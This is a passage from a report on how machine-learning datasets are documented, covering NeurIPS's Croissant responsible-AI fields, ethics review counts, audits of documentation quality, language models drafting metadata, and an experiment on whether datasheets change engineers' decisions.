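| Zenodo | 4 | 4 |
| Other registries | 34 | 34 |
| No public address given | 72 | 3 |

Many of the 72 papers without an address present methods or testing procedures, so they may have had no dataset to describe. Only two of the other 425 lacked a file, in large part because hosting sites generate the files.

The count of 426 also shows only that a file existed, so it could include files with no information about the people in the data. NeurIPS found that 11.9% of initial submissions in 2025 lacked licence information, which is a core field.

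### The eight RAI fields of 2026

The table pairs each required field with the closest datasheet questions. The matches in the third column are approximate because NeurIPS did not derive the fields one by one from the datasheet.

| RAI field | What authors enter | Nearest datasheet questions |
|---|---|---|
| Data limitations | Gaps, quality problems and uses they advise against | Errors and missing information (Composition); unsuitable tasks (Uses) |
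| Data biases | Groups or situations that are over- or under-represented | Subpopulations; whether a sample represents the larger population (Composition) |
| Personal or sensitive information | The kinds present, such as age or health | Sensitive data; identification (Composition) |
| Data use cases | What the data should measure, evidence that it does, and which uses they have validated | Suitable tasks (Uses) |
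| Social impact | Benefits, risks of misuse and precautions already taken | Possible harm (Uses); impact assessment (Collection) |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no | None |
| Source datasets | Addresses of the datasets they built on | Source of the data (Collection); third-party restrictions (Distribution) |
| Provenance activities | How they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and who did the work | Methods, dates and workers (Collection); cleaning and labelling (Preprocessing) |

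Some of these fields require more than the datasheet does. Authors must give evidence that the data measures what they think it measures, and the social impact field brings back the 2018 draft's question about reducing harm.

NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, the online form for filling in the fields, gives fuller instructions. Authors whose dataset contains no personal or sensitive information must say so instead of skipping the field. Those who removed identifying details should describe the remaining risk. Anyone who used crowdworkers should report how they were paid.

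The editor's list of sensitive categories is weaker than the datasheet's because it omits race, sexual orientation, biometric data, criminal history and government identification. It includes gender, age, location, language, culture, socio-economic status, health, and political or religious beliefs. The list isn't meant to be complete, but an author who works through it for a set of portraits could report age and gender and never mention that faces are biometric data.

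Of the nine datasheet questions reserved for data about people, four have no RAI field of their own.

| Datasheet question | Nearest place in a 2026 submission |
|---|---|
| Did people receive notice, and in what words? | Checklist items 14 and 15, if the authors count the work as research on human subjects |
| Did they consent, and in what words? | The guidance to checklist item 13; the editor's instructions on personal information |
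| Could they withdraw consent? | None |
| How long may the creators keep the data? | None |

The editor does instruct authors to document the "legal and ethical basis" for including personal information. A careful team would describe consent there, but a less careful one could write that the posts were public. For medical data, authors should also report whether there was an ethics review and its outcome. The forum team would have to decide whether patients' posts are medical data, and it has a motive to decide that they aren't.

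The missing basis could also affect readers outside the conference, because MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* lists the personal information field as the one for regulatory compliance.

### What the validator can check

Before submitting, authors run their Croissant file through a free online validator. According to NeurIPS, it checks whether the file is valid JSON (a standard text format for data), whether it follows Croissant's rules, whether all the required RAI fields are present, and whether the dataset's records load within a reasonable time.

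These checks are good at catching broken links and forgotten fields, which would otherwise waste reviewers' time, but they can't show whether an entry is true. The forum team could fill in the personal information field in several ways.

| Entry | Passes the four checks? | What a user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Field left out | No | Nothing |
| "None" | Yes | Something false |
| "Contains health data" | Yes | The kind of data |
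| "Every post is about its writer's health. We removed usernames, but a search for any sentence may find the original post. We asked nobody for consent." | Yes | The kind of data, the remaining risk, and that nobody consented |

A better program could catch the false "None" by searching the posts for the names of medicines. It still couldn't check a claim about consent, because the evidence for consent is a form or a message outside the dataset.

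Al Attrach and colleagues unintentionally show how short a valid entry can be. Their program writes the core fields by inspecting the files, and authors type in the RAI text. In the published example, which describes a sample of hospital records called MIMIC-IV, the whole entry on personal information is "De-identified per HIPAA Safe Harbor". This gives the rule the creators followed but leaves out whether patients agreed, whether a review board approved the release, and how easily someone could still recognise a patient. The entry is only meant to demonstrate the program, but a busy author could easily copy its style.

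### What reviewers look for

After the deadline, NeurIPS generates a report from each Croissant file and gives it to the paper's reviewers. For a new dataset, they must check five things:

- The Croissant file is valid.
- The RAI fields are complete.
- They can open the data without a personal request.
- The paper is anonymous, or has a good reason not to be.
- The automatic report shows no problems.

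NeurIPS tells reviewers to read the report's entries and judge for themselves whether the authors have adequately documented limitations, biases, sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. Authors can correct unclear text during the review. Reviewers should report empty or placeholder text to the area chair, who oversees the paper's review, and NeurIPS may then reject the paper outright.

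The five mandatory checks don't cover consent or ethical review. But reviewers of user studies must confirm that the authors supplied documents showing a review board's approval and paid participants fairly. This difference is hard to justify from a participant's point of view. A person whose medical history is in a published dataset depends on a reviewer noticing the problem, even though both checks are required for someone who spends an hour testing a chatbot.

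Reviewers don't always look at the data either. In a survey NeurIPS sent after announcing its 2025 acceptance decisions, 11% of respondents said they had judged datasets from the paper alone. Only 155 of the 2,680 reviewers replied, and they were probably more conscientious than average, so the true share may be higher. Among respondents, 69% found the automatic reports useful, though several wanted shorter ones. Researchers who scored the documentation of earlier NeurIPS datasets have proposed adding a reviewer dedicated to documentation.

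### When a paper goes to ethics reviewers

Reviewers should flag a paper for ethics review if it appears to raise an ethical problem and they don't feel able to judge its seriousness or suggest a remedy. One official example is a reviewer who is unsure whether the collection of a dataset "respects privacy and consent". A reviewer who knows what the forum team should have done can say so in the ordinary review.

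Ethics reviewers are volunteers who each take up to five papers. NeurIPS (2026) explains that they describe a paper's risks and recommend changes, but only the main committee decides whether to accept it. In rare cases, the committee rejects papers for gross violations of the code, and it has invited those authors to revise and resubmit.

In 2026, emergency ethics reviews could arrive until August 13, but the authors' scheduled discussion with reviewers ended on August 3, so a team whose paper was flagged late might have had no chance to reply.

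NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish its ethics reviews. This protects authors from suspicion over a mistaken flag, but people who later use the dataset can't normally find out that an expert had doubts about consent.

### What happened to flagged papers

The ethics chairs have published counts for several years.

| Year of the dataset track | Papers flagged | What is known about them |
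|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | NeurIPS rejected one, partly for ethical reasons |
| 2022, counted that year | 81 | 31 had confirmed problems |
| 2022, counted a year later | 112 of 447 (25%) | No outcomes given |
| 2023 | 107 of 976 (11%) | No outcomes given |

The 2021 figure is low because the organisers added the track to ethics review only after the process had begun. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), who ran the process, also describes outcomes in the main track. Ethics reviewers mostly recommended that authors discuss the problem in the paper. Some wanted restrictions on distribution, a different dataset or better documentation. NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that their authors made changes, and all eight eventually appeared. It rejected another because its authors couldn't have made the necessary changes in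 time.

In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) classed two of the 31 confirmed problems as minor and 25 as serious. For the other four, they recommended rejection or conditional acceptance and left the decision to the track's chairs. The concerns included consent, privacy, scraping and people's ability to withdraw from a dataset. Luccioni and colleagues didn't require review-board approval, because access to such boards varies greatly between countries.

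Ethics reviewers that year often recommended a better datasheet, with more on consent, privacy and outside oversight of data collection. Authors can realistically do this in a few weeks, and it helps downstream users, but it does much less for the people in the data. Even if the forum team adds a frank paragraph about consent, the patients' posts are still published without their knowledge.

The share of dataset papers that reviewers flagged fell by more than half between 2022 and 2023, according to NeurIPS (2023). Its ethics chairs believe that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the figures are weak evidence for this. The chairs labelled their statistics preliminary, and their count of flagged papers for 2022 is well above the 81 that Luccioni and colleagues reported. With the lower count, the share fell less, from 18% to 11%, and the number of flagged papers rose.

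Flags also depend heavily on who reviews a paper. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 main-track papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Some flags were mistaken, since reviewers occasionally flagged papers they simply disliked. Even so, the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that a dataset's creators treated people properly.

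### The checklist for language research

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language and computers, uses a Responsible NLP (natural language processing) Research checklist. ACL Rolling Review, the society's peer-review service, based it largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist and added material from two others, one on responsible data use and one on reproducibility. Authors must complete the checklist and discuss limitations and any social impact in the paper itself.

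In 2025, EMNLP, a large conference in the field, decided to print the answers as an appendix to each accepted paper. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) warns that misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. The organisers hoped that publication would make authors more careful. That seems plausible, because anyone who knows a dataset, including people whose data is in it, can challenge a published answer about it.

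However, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, a substantial number of reviewers wrongly request a full ethics review because a checklist is incomplete. Under the guidelines, they should inform the responsible editor instead. This saves ethics reviewers' time, but a blank answer about consent may be the only visible sign that something went wrong.

The ACL's answers are attached to the paper, while a Croissant file comes with the dataset. An engineer who downloads the data from Hugging Face and never opens the paper is therefore more likely to see the Croissant file.

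### Coverage against explanation

Compulsory fields get better coverage. When the RAI fields were optional, hardly anyone used them, whereas almost every 2025 paper with a dataset address had the compulsory Croissant file. Standard fields also let people search thousands of datasets for health data, or list every dataset derived from one that its creators have withdrawn. Nobody could do that reliably with datasheets scattered through PDF appendices.

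Croissant's fields record less explanation than a datasheet, and filling them in prompts less of the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted when they refused to call their questions a checklist. A creator can fill in the "personal or sensitive information" field without opening the consent form, but one who must quote the form has to reread it and may notice that it doesn't allow public release. Al Attrach and colleagues, who promote Croissant, acknowledge that datasheets are still needed to document how creators collected their data and chose whom to include.

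A Croissant field can hold several paragraphs, so the format has room for the explanation. It is missing because NeurIPS chose a minimal set of fields and left out notice, consent and withdrawal. There is a reasonable case for keeping the set small, since authors complained about the burden of Croissant in 2024 and might answer a longer list carelessly. But these questions would apply only to data about people, and a team that asked nobody for consent could answer all of them in two sentences.

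Until NeurIPS adds such fields, authors can put a full datasheet in the paper's appendix and summarise its answers on consent in the personal information field. The forum team would then have to state that it never told the patients, and reviewers and anyone who downloads the posts could read that statement.

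## How complete and how reliable the answers are

Conferences can require authors to document their data, but only reading the documentation shows what authors actually write. Several research teams have read it, and their counts vary with the datasets they chose, where they looked, and how little detail they accepted as an answer.

### Consent and privacy in voice datasets

In *TEDI* (2025), Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues at Sony AI examined the documentation of 114 datasets that contain human voices, such as speech recordings and videos of people singing. A voice can identify a person and reveal their health or mood. The researchers began with datasets that had more than ten citations and added others they knew to be widely used or recent, so the sample leans towards well-known datasets.

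TEDI (Trustworthy and Ethical Dataset Indicators) has 143 indicators, each worded as a question about the documentation, such as "Does the document mention that data subjects provided consent?" Nine concern consent. The evidence can come from a paper, a datasheet, or the creators' website. The table shows how the four possible answers apply to the indicator on whether consent was voluntary.

| What the documentation contains | TEDI answer |
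|---|---|
| The dataset has no data subjects | Not applicable |
| Nothing about whether people could refuse | No |
| "We did not ask the speakers for consent" | No |
| "Taking part was voluntary" | Yes |
| "Taking part was voluntary", followed by the message that speakers received | Yes, with evidence or justification |

This scale's best feature is that it separates the two kinds of yes, because a bare "yes" gives readers nothing to examine. Hutiri and colleagues stress that a positive answer shows only that the information is available, not that the dataset meets an ethical standard.

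On this scale, "No" means that the information is missing, so creators who admit they never asked for consent get the same answer as creators who avoid the subject.

The researchers expected sparse documentation, so they scored whole categories instead of each of the 143 indicators. A dataset got a "yes" for consent if its documentation satisfied any one of the nine consent indicators. A dataset with a single sentence about consent therefore scored the same as one that included the whole consent form.

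Even on this lenient count, most creators ignored consent and privacy, which were notably absent from the documentation of scraped and derived datasets. The main data was scraped in 30% of the sample and came from earlier datasets in another 25%. Licensing was the only ethical topic that more than half the datasets covered, and naming a licence was enough to count.

Creators who recruited people reported more. For over half of the crowdsourced datasets, they mentioned some form of control for participants, such as a chance to give feedback on the task, and for just over half they reported whether participants were paid. Very few creators of any kind covered maintenance, such as a process for removing a person's record.

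People may have consented even when a dataset's documentation doesn't say so, particularly if the dataset is derived from existing data. Many of the derived datasets in the sample reuse audiobooks from LibriVox, whose volunteers record books for free public use. Dataset creators may not have repeated what these volunteers agreed to, so downstream users have to find that out themselves.

Sony AI also has some stake in the result, since it built FHIBE by paying people who consented. But Hutiri and colleagues published their annotations, so others can check them. Big datasets generally come from scraping, but their sample includes one large exception, Common Voice, for which volunteers have recorded over 30,000 hours of speech.

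### Three counts of the same conference

Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, graded the documentation of 60 datasets from the conference's dataset track. Their rubric has 18 elements, including ethics, data collection and reusability. Each element has a minimum standard, which a dataset passes or fails. Datasets that pass then receive full, partial or no marks for excellence. The researchers refined the rubric on 30 datasets and applied the final version to another 30, ten each from 2021, 2022 and 2023. Two reviewers graded each dataset in this second group.

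Fewer than 20% of those 30 earned full or partial marks for excellence on ethics. Even creators who documented informed consent and weighed benefits against harms mostly wrote no more than ethics checklists require.

The median dataset met 78% of the minimum standards in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023, a fall from about 14 to 11 of the rubric's 18 elements. With only ten datasets a year, the fall could easily be due to chance, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of improvement.

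The rubric is also demanding. Every dataset failed the two elements that require authors to reflect on how their backgrounds shaped their choices and to measure the dataset's environmental footprint. Neither element covers whether people consented, but together they lowered every dataset's pass rate by 11 percentage points.

Wu, Ajmani and colleagues covered more papers in less depth in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (2024). They read all the track's dataset papers from 2021 and 2022, and 80 of the 193 from 2023. Of these 238 papers, 96 (40%) contained any discussion of ethics, possible harm or broader impact, in the paper itself or its supplementary material. The sample includes datasets on subjects such as geography, so the share is probably higher among papers on datasets about people.

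In the 96 papers, authors usually treated privacy as a matter of removing identifying details. One team, for example, planned to inspect its street images for faces and number plates. Wu and colleagues found little discussion of consent or of what privacy rights dataset creators owe to the people in their data.

A third study, *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024), used a language model to search 232 NeurIPS dataset papers from the same three years. The three studies give very different impressions of how often authors supplied a datasheet or something similar.

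| Count | What qualified | Share of papers or datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | A datasheet among the submitted materials | 48% in 2021, 62% in 2022, 53% in 2023 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | A datasheet, data statement or similar document | 80% in 2021, 50% in 2023 |
| Giner-Miguelez and colleagues | Any attachment documenting the dataset | 91% over all three years |

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Wu and colleagues didn't count datasheets that were only on the dataset's website, and they call their figures a lower bound. The fall from 80% to 50% is a difference of about three datasets. A fair reading is that at least half of the authors attached a datasheet, with no clear trend.

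### Journals, medical competitions and Hugging Face

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues compared the NeurIPS papers with 4,041 papers from *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, two journals in which researchers from many sciences describe their datasets. For the journal papers, they calculated the figures on social concerns and on the people in the data using only datasets about people, which made up 16.5% of the sample.

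| Information in the paper | Data journals | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalises | 8% | 65% |
| Social concerns, such as bias and privacy | 12% | 58% |
| Maintenance policy | 0.4% | 54% |
| Demographic profile of the people in the data | 64% | 38% |
| Profile of the people who collected it | 4% | 3% |
| Profile of the people who labelled it | 4% | 2% |

When the researchers checked about 1% of the papers by hand, they found that the language model was right about 95% of the time on whether a paper discussed limits and social concerns. Errors of that size can't explain a gap between 12% and 58%, but they are as large as the figures for profiles of collectors and labellers, so those figures show only that such profiles are rare.

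The researchers attribute much of this pattern to submission rules. The journals explicitly ask where data came from and what it is good for, and over 95% of their authors explain both. NeurIPS encouraged authors to use datasheets and similar templates, and its authors wrote far more about limits and maintenance than the journals' authors did. The two communities differ in other ways, but this is good evidence that authors tend to answer what a publisher asks. Journal authors describe the people in the data better, probably because health researchers routinely report patients' demographics.

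Documentation of medical datasets has large gaps too. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found that for 40% of competition tasks, organisers didn't report how they removed identifying details. They gave no information about ethics approval for 35% of the tasks to which it applied, and reported the patients' sex distribution for only 30% of tasks.

Most datasets never pass through a conference, a journal or a competition. Hugging Face shows a description page, called a "dataset card", for each dataset it hosts. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed 7,433 of these cards in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads.

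That comparison is reassuring for users, since the datasets they are most likely to choose are the best documented. But the section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, bias and limitations, made up only 2.1% of the text, so a complete card can still contain almost nothing about the people in the data.

### Counts from 2026

In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) studied papers about some of the most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face. Human annotators checked 102 papers for information on 30 Croissant metadata fields. All 102 described intended uses and 95% described limitations, but only 30% mentioned personal or sensitive information. A language model read a further 500 papers, without human checking, and found mentions of personal or sensitive information in 26%.

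These figures understate how much is documented, because Arda and colleagues ignored dataset cards and other pages outside the paper. By the same measure, only 24% of the papers stated a licence. Some of the datasets also contain no personal data, although their creators could have said so in a sentence. All the papers predate the 2026 NeurIPS rule that made the field on personal information compulsory, so the 30% could be a baseline for judging whether the rule works.

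Another count from 2026 concerns the workers who label data or judge a model's output. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025.

| Detail of the labelling task | Tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited workers | 90% |
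| Workers' expertise | 87% |
| Number of items labelled | 86% |
| Whether the instructions are available | 34% |
| Workers' language proficiency | 24% |
| Workers' training | 19% |

Authors were better at documenting tasks that produced a new dataset than tasks that evaluated a model. The researchers found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "manual annotation", and they warn that authors who mention labelling there may also describe it more fully than others do.

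### Self-reported answers

All these researchers counted what creators wrote, and usually nobody checks whether it is true. The Croissant validator tests only the form of a file. Outsiders who have looked further have found serious errors, including an estimated 100 million or more unblurred faces in CommonPool and wrong categories for over half of the licences stated on Hugging Face.

Readers rely on a datasheet's description of work they didn't see, as they do with most scientific papers. They trust a paper's account of an experiment because other laboratories can repeat the work and cheats risk their reputations. This is a good defence of datasheets for claims about the data itself, since anyone with a copy can count faces or search for phone numbers.

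Answers about consent are hard to check because the evidence is in the creators' files and the participants' memories. Quoting the consent form helps a little, because a participant who reads the datasheet can then object that they signed something else. If an approval number for the ethical review is given, as in the paper on SOPHIAS, the Madrid recordings of student presentations, a sceptical reader can ask the committee about it.

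Readers also make mistakes. Two people working independently for Kunilovskaya and colleagues recorded the details of the same labelling task and agreed on 79% of the entries. They disagreed most where authors had described their procedures vaguely.

For *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) had experts assess NeurIPS papers, then used a language model to help recheck 100 of the experts' judgements. The researchers concluded that 26% of these were wrong, although a second expert had already reviewed them. A vague answer can therefore mislead a careful reader even if it is true.

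### Candour and lawsuits

The Partnership on AI warns that honest answers can be used against the people who write them. An engineer may be willing to write "we asked nobody", but a lawyer may suggest "not applicable" instead. None of the counts distinguish blanks left on legal advice from blanks left through carelessness, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Dataset creators also have little incentive to be candid. Answering "no" about consent earns no credit on TEDI's scale, and a company comparing two scraped datasets may prefer the one whose creators said nothing about it.

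Leaving a question blank may protect a dataset's creators less than they expect. Hong and colleagues found passports and medical details in CommonPool without needing an admission from its creators. In a lawsuit, a court can also order a company to hand over emails and contracts, which may reveal facts the datasheet left out, in less careful language. A false "yes" is more dangerous than a blank or a "no", because users may rely on it.

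This reply is stronger for large companies, which can expect lawsuits anyway, than for a small research team whose dataset might otherwise attract no attention. Creators can reduce the risk by stating facts and leaving out legal conclusions. For example, they can write "We collected public posts and did not contact their writers," which gives users the information they need, without conceding that anyone broke a law.

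### Box-ticking

A required form can also produce answers that meet the requirement without helping readers or committing the writer to anything. Winata and colleagues argue that authors often supply vague metadata and that reviewers lack the time and guidance to interpret it, so the checks risk becoming formalities. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a review of impact statements in NeurIPS papers from 2021, whose authors typically left it to other practitioners to prevent harm.

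The ACL's Responsible NLP checklist, introduced in 2022, offers a test of whether forms change what authors write. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each labelling task by the share of relevant details that its paper reported. They projected the trend from before the checklist forward and compared it with the actual scores. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and then grew more slowly than before. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

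This doesn't show that the checklist failed, because it was based on an earlier NeurIPS checklist and authors may already have changed their habits by 2022. The researchers also found that reporting levelled off at about the same time for tasks that created new datasets, so the growing number of papers that only evaluate models, which tend to report less, doesn't seem to explain the slowdown.

The comparison with data journals suggests that asking questions increases coverage, which is the best reply to the criticism that datasheets encourage box-ticking. Questions that require authors to quote the consent form are also hard to answer thoughtlessly. A conference that asked such questions would still get some careless answers, but reviewers could spot them more easily.

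### People who are not asked

Dataset creators answer on behalf of the people in the data and the workers who processed it, and either group might give a different account. A creator may describe consent as voluntary even though a student felt unable to refuse a teacher, or a manager may report that workers followed clear instructions even though the instructions changed every week.

For *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli, Yang and colleagues worked for two and a half years with data workers at two companies that collect and label data for clients, one in Bulgaria and one in Argentina. They used 33 interviews and five design workshops to explore what documentation would be useful to the workers. They propose documenting how data is produced, including how people worked and under what conditions, as well as the finished dataset.

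Existing documentation contains little information about the people who help create datasets. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that NeurIPS authors profiled the people who labelled their data in only 2% of cases. Wu and colleagues found that 13 of the 41 papers that used crowdworkers didn't name the platform where they recruited them, which makes it hard for others to investigate working conditions.

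Creators can reply that they know things the others don't, such as who will receive the data and how long they will keep it. They also can't consult the millions of strangers in a scraped dataset. Collecting more information about workers can also be intrusive, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against letting calls for demographic detail pressure researchers into collecting sensitive facts they don't need.

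These replies give reasons for creators to write the datasheet, but no reason to keep the draft from everyone else. The SOPHIAS researchers could have sent their answers to all 65 students. Sony AI has contact details for FHIBE's 1,981 participants and could invite their comments. For posts copied from a patients' forum, the moderators and a few dozen members could check whether the datasheet describes the forum's customs correctly. The datasheet could then report who read the draft, what they disputed, and whether the creators changed anything. Workers would need a way to comment anonymously, since they may depend on the creator for their next job.

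### Scored rubrics

Winata and colleagues want to replace open-ended questions with categories that reviewers can compare. Their rubric, DataRubrics, covers ten aspects of a dataset, including its sources, the people or models that labelled it, quality checks and languages. Whoever applies it must choose a label, explain the choice and cite the part of the paper that supports it. This is a clear improvement on a checklist with only yes, no and "not applicable", because a second reader can look up the cited passage.

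However, none of the ten aspects is consent or privacy. A dataset of stolen medical records could score well if experts had labelled it carefully and the creators had released their code. Bhardwaj and colleagues score ethics, but only as one of 18 elements, so a dataset could fail on ethics and still have a good average score. A rubric for data about people should report consent separately.

A rubric also needs consequences. Winata and colleagues found that accepted NeurIPS papers were about as likely as rejected ones to include labelling guidelines. They see this as a sign that the conference's standards influence even rejected papers. It could equally mean that good documentation has little effect on whether reviewers accept a paper.

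If scores affected acceptance, authors would start writing for the rubric. This would sometimes be useful, for example when an author added the consent form to gain a point. But giving points for merely mentioning a topic would encourage padding, so the rubric should give points only for evidence.

### A documentation reviewer

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose that NeurIPS appoint reviewers who examine only documentation and whose findings influence acceptance. They could begin with papers that others flag, as ethics reviewers do, and later join every paper's review team. After practice, applying the rubric to a dataset took about an hour on average.

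At that rate, one documentation review for each of the 1,995 submissions in 2025 would have taken about 2,000 hours. If each volunteer had reviewed five papers, the limit for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS would have needed about 400 people, a large number but far fewer than the 2,680 reviewers the track already had. If only 11% of submissions had received a documentation review, the share that reviewers flagged for ethics review in 2023, about 44 people would have been enough.

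Volunteers would need training to use the rubric consistently. In the final round, the reviewers using it agreed closely, with a median of 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect consistency. But they had practised over several rounds and could revise their scores after reading each other's comments. Volunteers new to the rubric would probably agree less.

A documentation reviewer still reads only what authors supply. But authors who want their paper accepted have a strong reason to produce a missing consent form, and the reviewer could ask to see it in confidence if publishing it would cause problems. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that auditing documents can itself turn into box-ticking and can't replace talking to the creators or watching them work.

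### Outside audits

An independent auditor can examine the data itself, as Hong and colleagues did with CommonPool. Such audits are the best check on claims about identification and sensitive content. But they usually happen after release, when users already have copies, and an auditor who has only the public files can't check consent.

Checking a datasheet's answers would require the dataset's creators to open their records. Suppose a dataset contains photographs of 2,000 people, and its creators say that everyone signed a consent form. An auditor could pick 100 people at random and ask to see their forms. If all 100 are in order, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the forms are missing or defective. If the auditor checked 300 and found no problems, the limit would fall to about 1%. The auditor could also phone a few participants and ask what they thought they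 were agreeing to, which could reveal problems that the forms don't show.

Such an audit would cost little compared with making the dataset, and the datasheet could name the auditor and report the sample size. Creators of scraped datasets have no consent forms to show, but an auditor could still test their claims about blurring, filtering and removal requests, for example by submitting a request and checking whether the image is removed.

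### Drafting by language models

Human review can't keep up with the number of datasets. Arda and colleagues report that people created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025. Reviewing each one for an hour would take about 220 full-time reviewers.

Language models are much cheaper than experts. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that experts' time on 61 papers cost about €6,300, or roughly €100 per paper. Running a language model over 1,995 papers cost €8,300, or about €4 each. The model's answers matched the experts' final, agreed labels 80% of the time, about as often as two experts matched each other before discussing their differences.

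Filling in Croissant fields is harder. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that read a dataset paper and completed all 30 fields. A correct answer scored 1 and an incorrect one 0, with partial credit for some near misses. Systems also scored 0 for filling in a field that the paper didn't cover. The top-ranked system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper at once, averaged 0.71.

| Field | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
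|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Limitations | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Social impact | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Biases | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Maintenance plan | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Personal or sensitive information | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The models were weakest on the topic that matters most to data subjects, although only 26 of the 88 test papers covered it. Another language model marked the answers for these fields. In a separate check, its marks matched those of human judges in 71.5% of cases and were usually more lenient when they differed, so the scores may be slightly too high.

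Annotators marked 43% of the faults they found in an earlier model's drafts as incomplete answers, 19.5% as information in the wrong field and only 9.7% as fabrication. Systems that divided the work into steps or among several model calls left blank between 11% and 15% of the responsible-AI entries that the papers documented, compared with 2.4% for a single reading.

Newer models will probably score higher, but they can't extract facts that nobody wrote down. If a paper doesn't mention consent, the correct output is an empty field, and someone still has to ask the creators. A plausible guess would be worse than a blank because it would look like the creators' answer.

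Gebru and colleagues also object that automation spares creators from thinking about their choices, which better accuracy wouldn't fix. Winata and colleagues, who favour automated scoring, agree that datasheets were designed to encourage this kind of reflection.

Human checking is the usual safeguard for answers drafted by a model, and Arda and colleagues inadvertently tested how much it changes. Their annotators created the reference answers by correcting drafts from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For ten papers, the researchers repeated the process with drafts from GPT-5.4, again with three people checking each entry. GPT-5.4's score on those papers rose from 0.67 to 0.93, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.82 to 0.63. The papers were the same, so the people correcting the drafts must have kept much of what each model wrote, and dataset creators with a deadline would probably keep more.

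Software is still better for counting files, listing formats and finding contradictions between a datasheet and a paper. For the sections about people, a model could generate questions for the creators instead of answering for them. Given the consent form before collection starts, it could generate a question such as "Your form mentions only university research. Why do you plan to release the data to companies?" The creators would have to write the answer themselves, while they could still change the form.

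## What engineers and later researchers do with the answers

Even a complete and truthful datasheet protects people only if its readers act on it. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether they do by giving engineers a dataset with ethical problems and listening to them as they worked.

### An experiment with 23 engineers

In July 2020, Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with training data, eight of them students, and gave a datasheet to 11 chosen at random. In the assignment everyone received, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software that would detect faces in its shops and later recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Participants had 171 sample photographs and about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use the full dataset.

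Boyd chose the photographs so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. She based the datasheet on the documentation of a real collection of faces, and altered some details so that nobody could look up the original. The datasheet acknowledged that the source was heavily male and white. It also stated that people had posted the photographs under permissive licences and that those pictured hadn't necessarily consented, but it didn't call this an ethical problem.

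Participants spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them about their plans and asked only at the end whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When participants first mentioned an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In reply to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
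| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 participants opened the datasheet without encouragement. The one who didn't was the only participant who never mentioned an issue. Three complained about the datasheet's length but went back to it when they had questions about the data.

Four participants raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, two of them at the passage about consent. Another participant read the whole datasheet, joking that they didn't care about much of it, including whether anyone could identify the people pictured. When they read that nobody had analysed the impact on data subjects, they said they were starting to feel uncomfortable.

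A datasheet can also reassure people too easily. One participant took its existence as a sign that someone had already discussed the concerns. The participant still read it critically, but a less careful reader might not have.

Four participants considered replacing the dataset, and all four had datasheets. But across both groups, only two participants suggested ways to address privacy or consent. Most proposals were about bias, partly because Boyd asked about it in the interview. Eight participants suggested collecting more data, which would make the dataset more balanced but could put more people's privacy at risk.

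The main result is promising but weak. If the datasheet had no effect, a difference at least this large in favour of the datasheet group would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. A study would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Some participants without a datasheet may have noticed a problem but thought it irrelevant to the task. Boyd points out that a datasheet would still serve its purpose if it only made clear that such problems are relevant.

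Simply asking people also worked well, since 22 of the 23 had named an issue by the end of the interview. A manager could easily ask the same question, although Boyd suspects that people who were asked at every meeting would start answering "no" out of habit. Asking also can't supply missing facts, and nobody could have learned from the photographs alone whether the people in them had consented.

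### Fourteen practitioners document their own data

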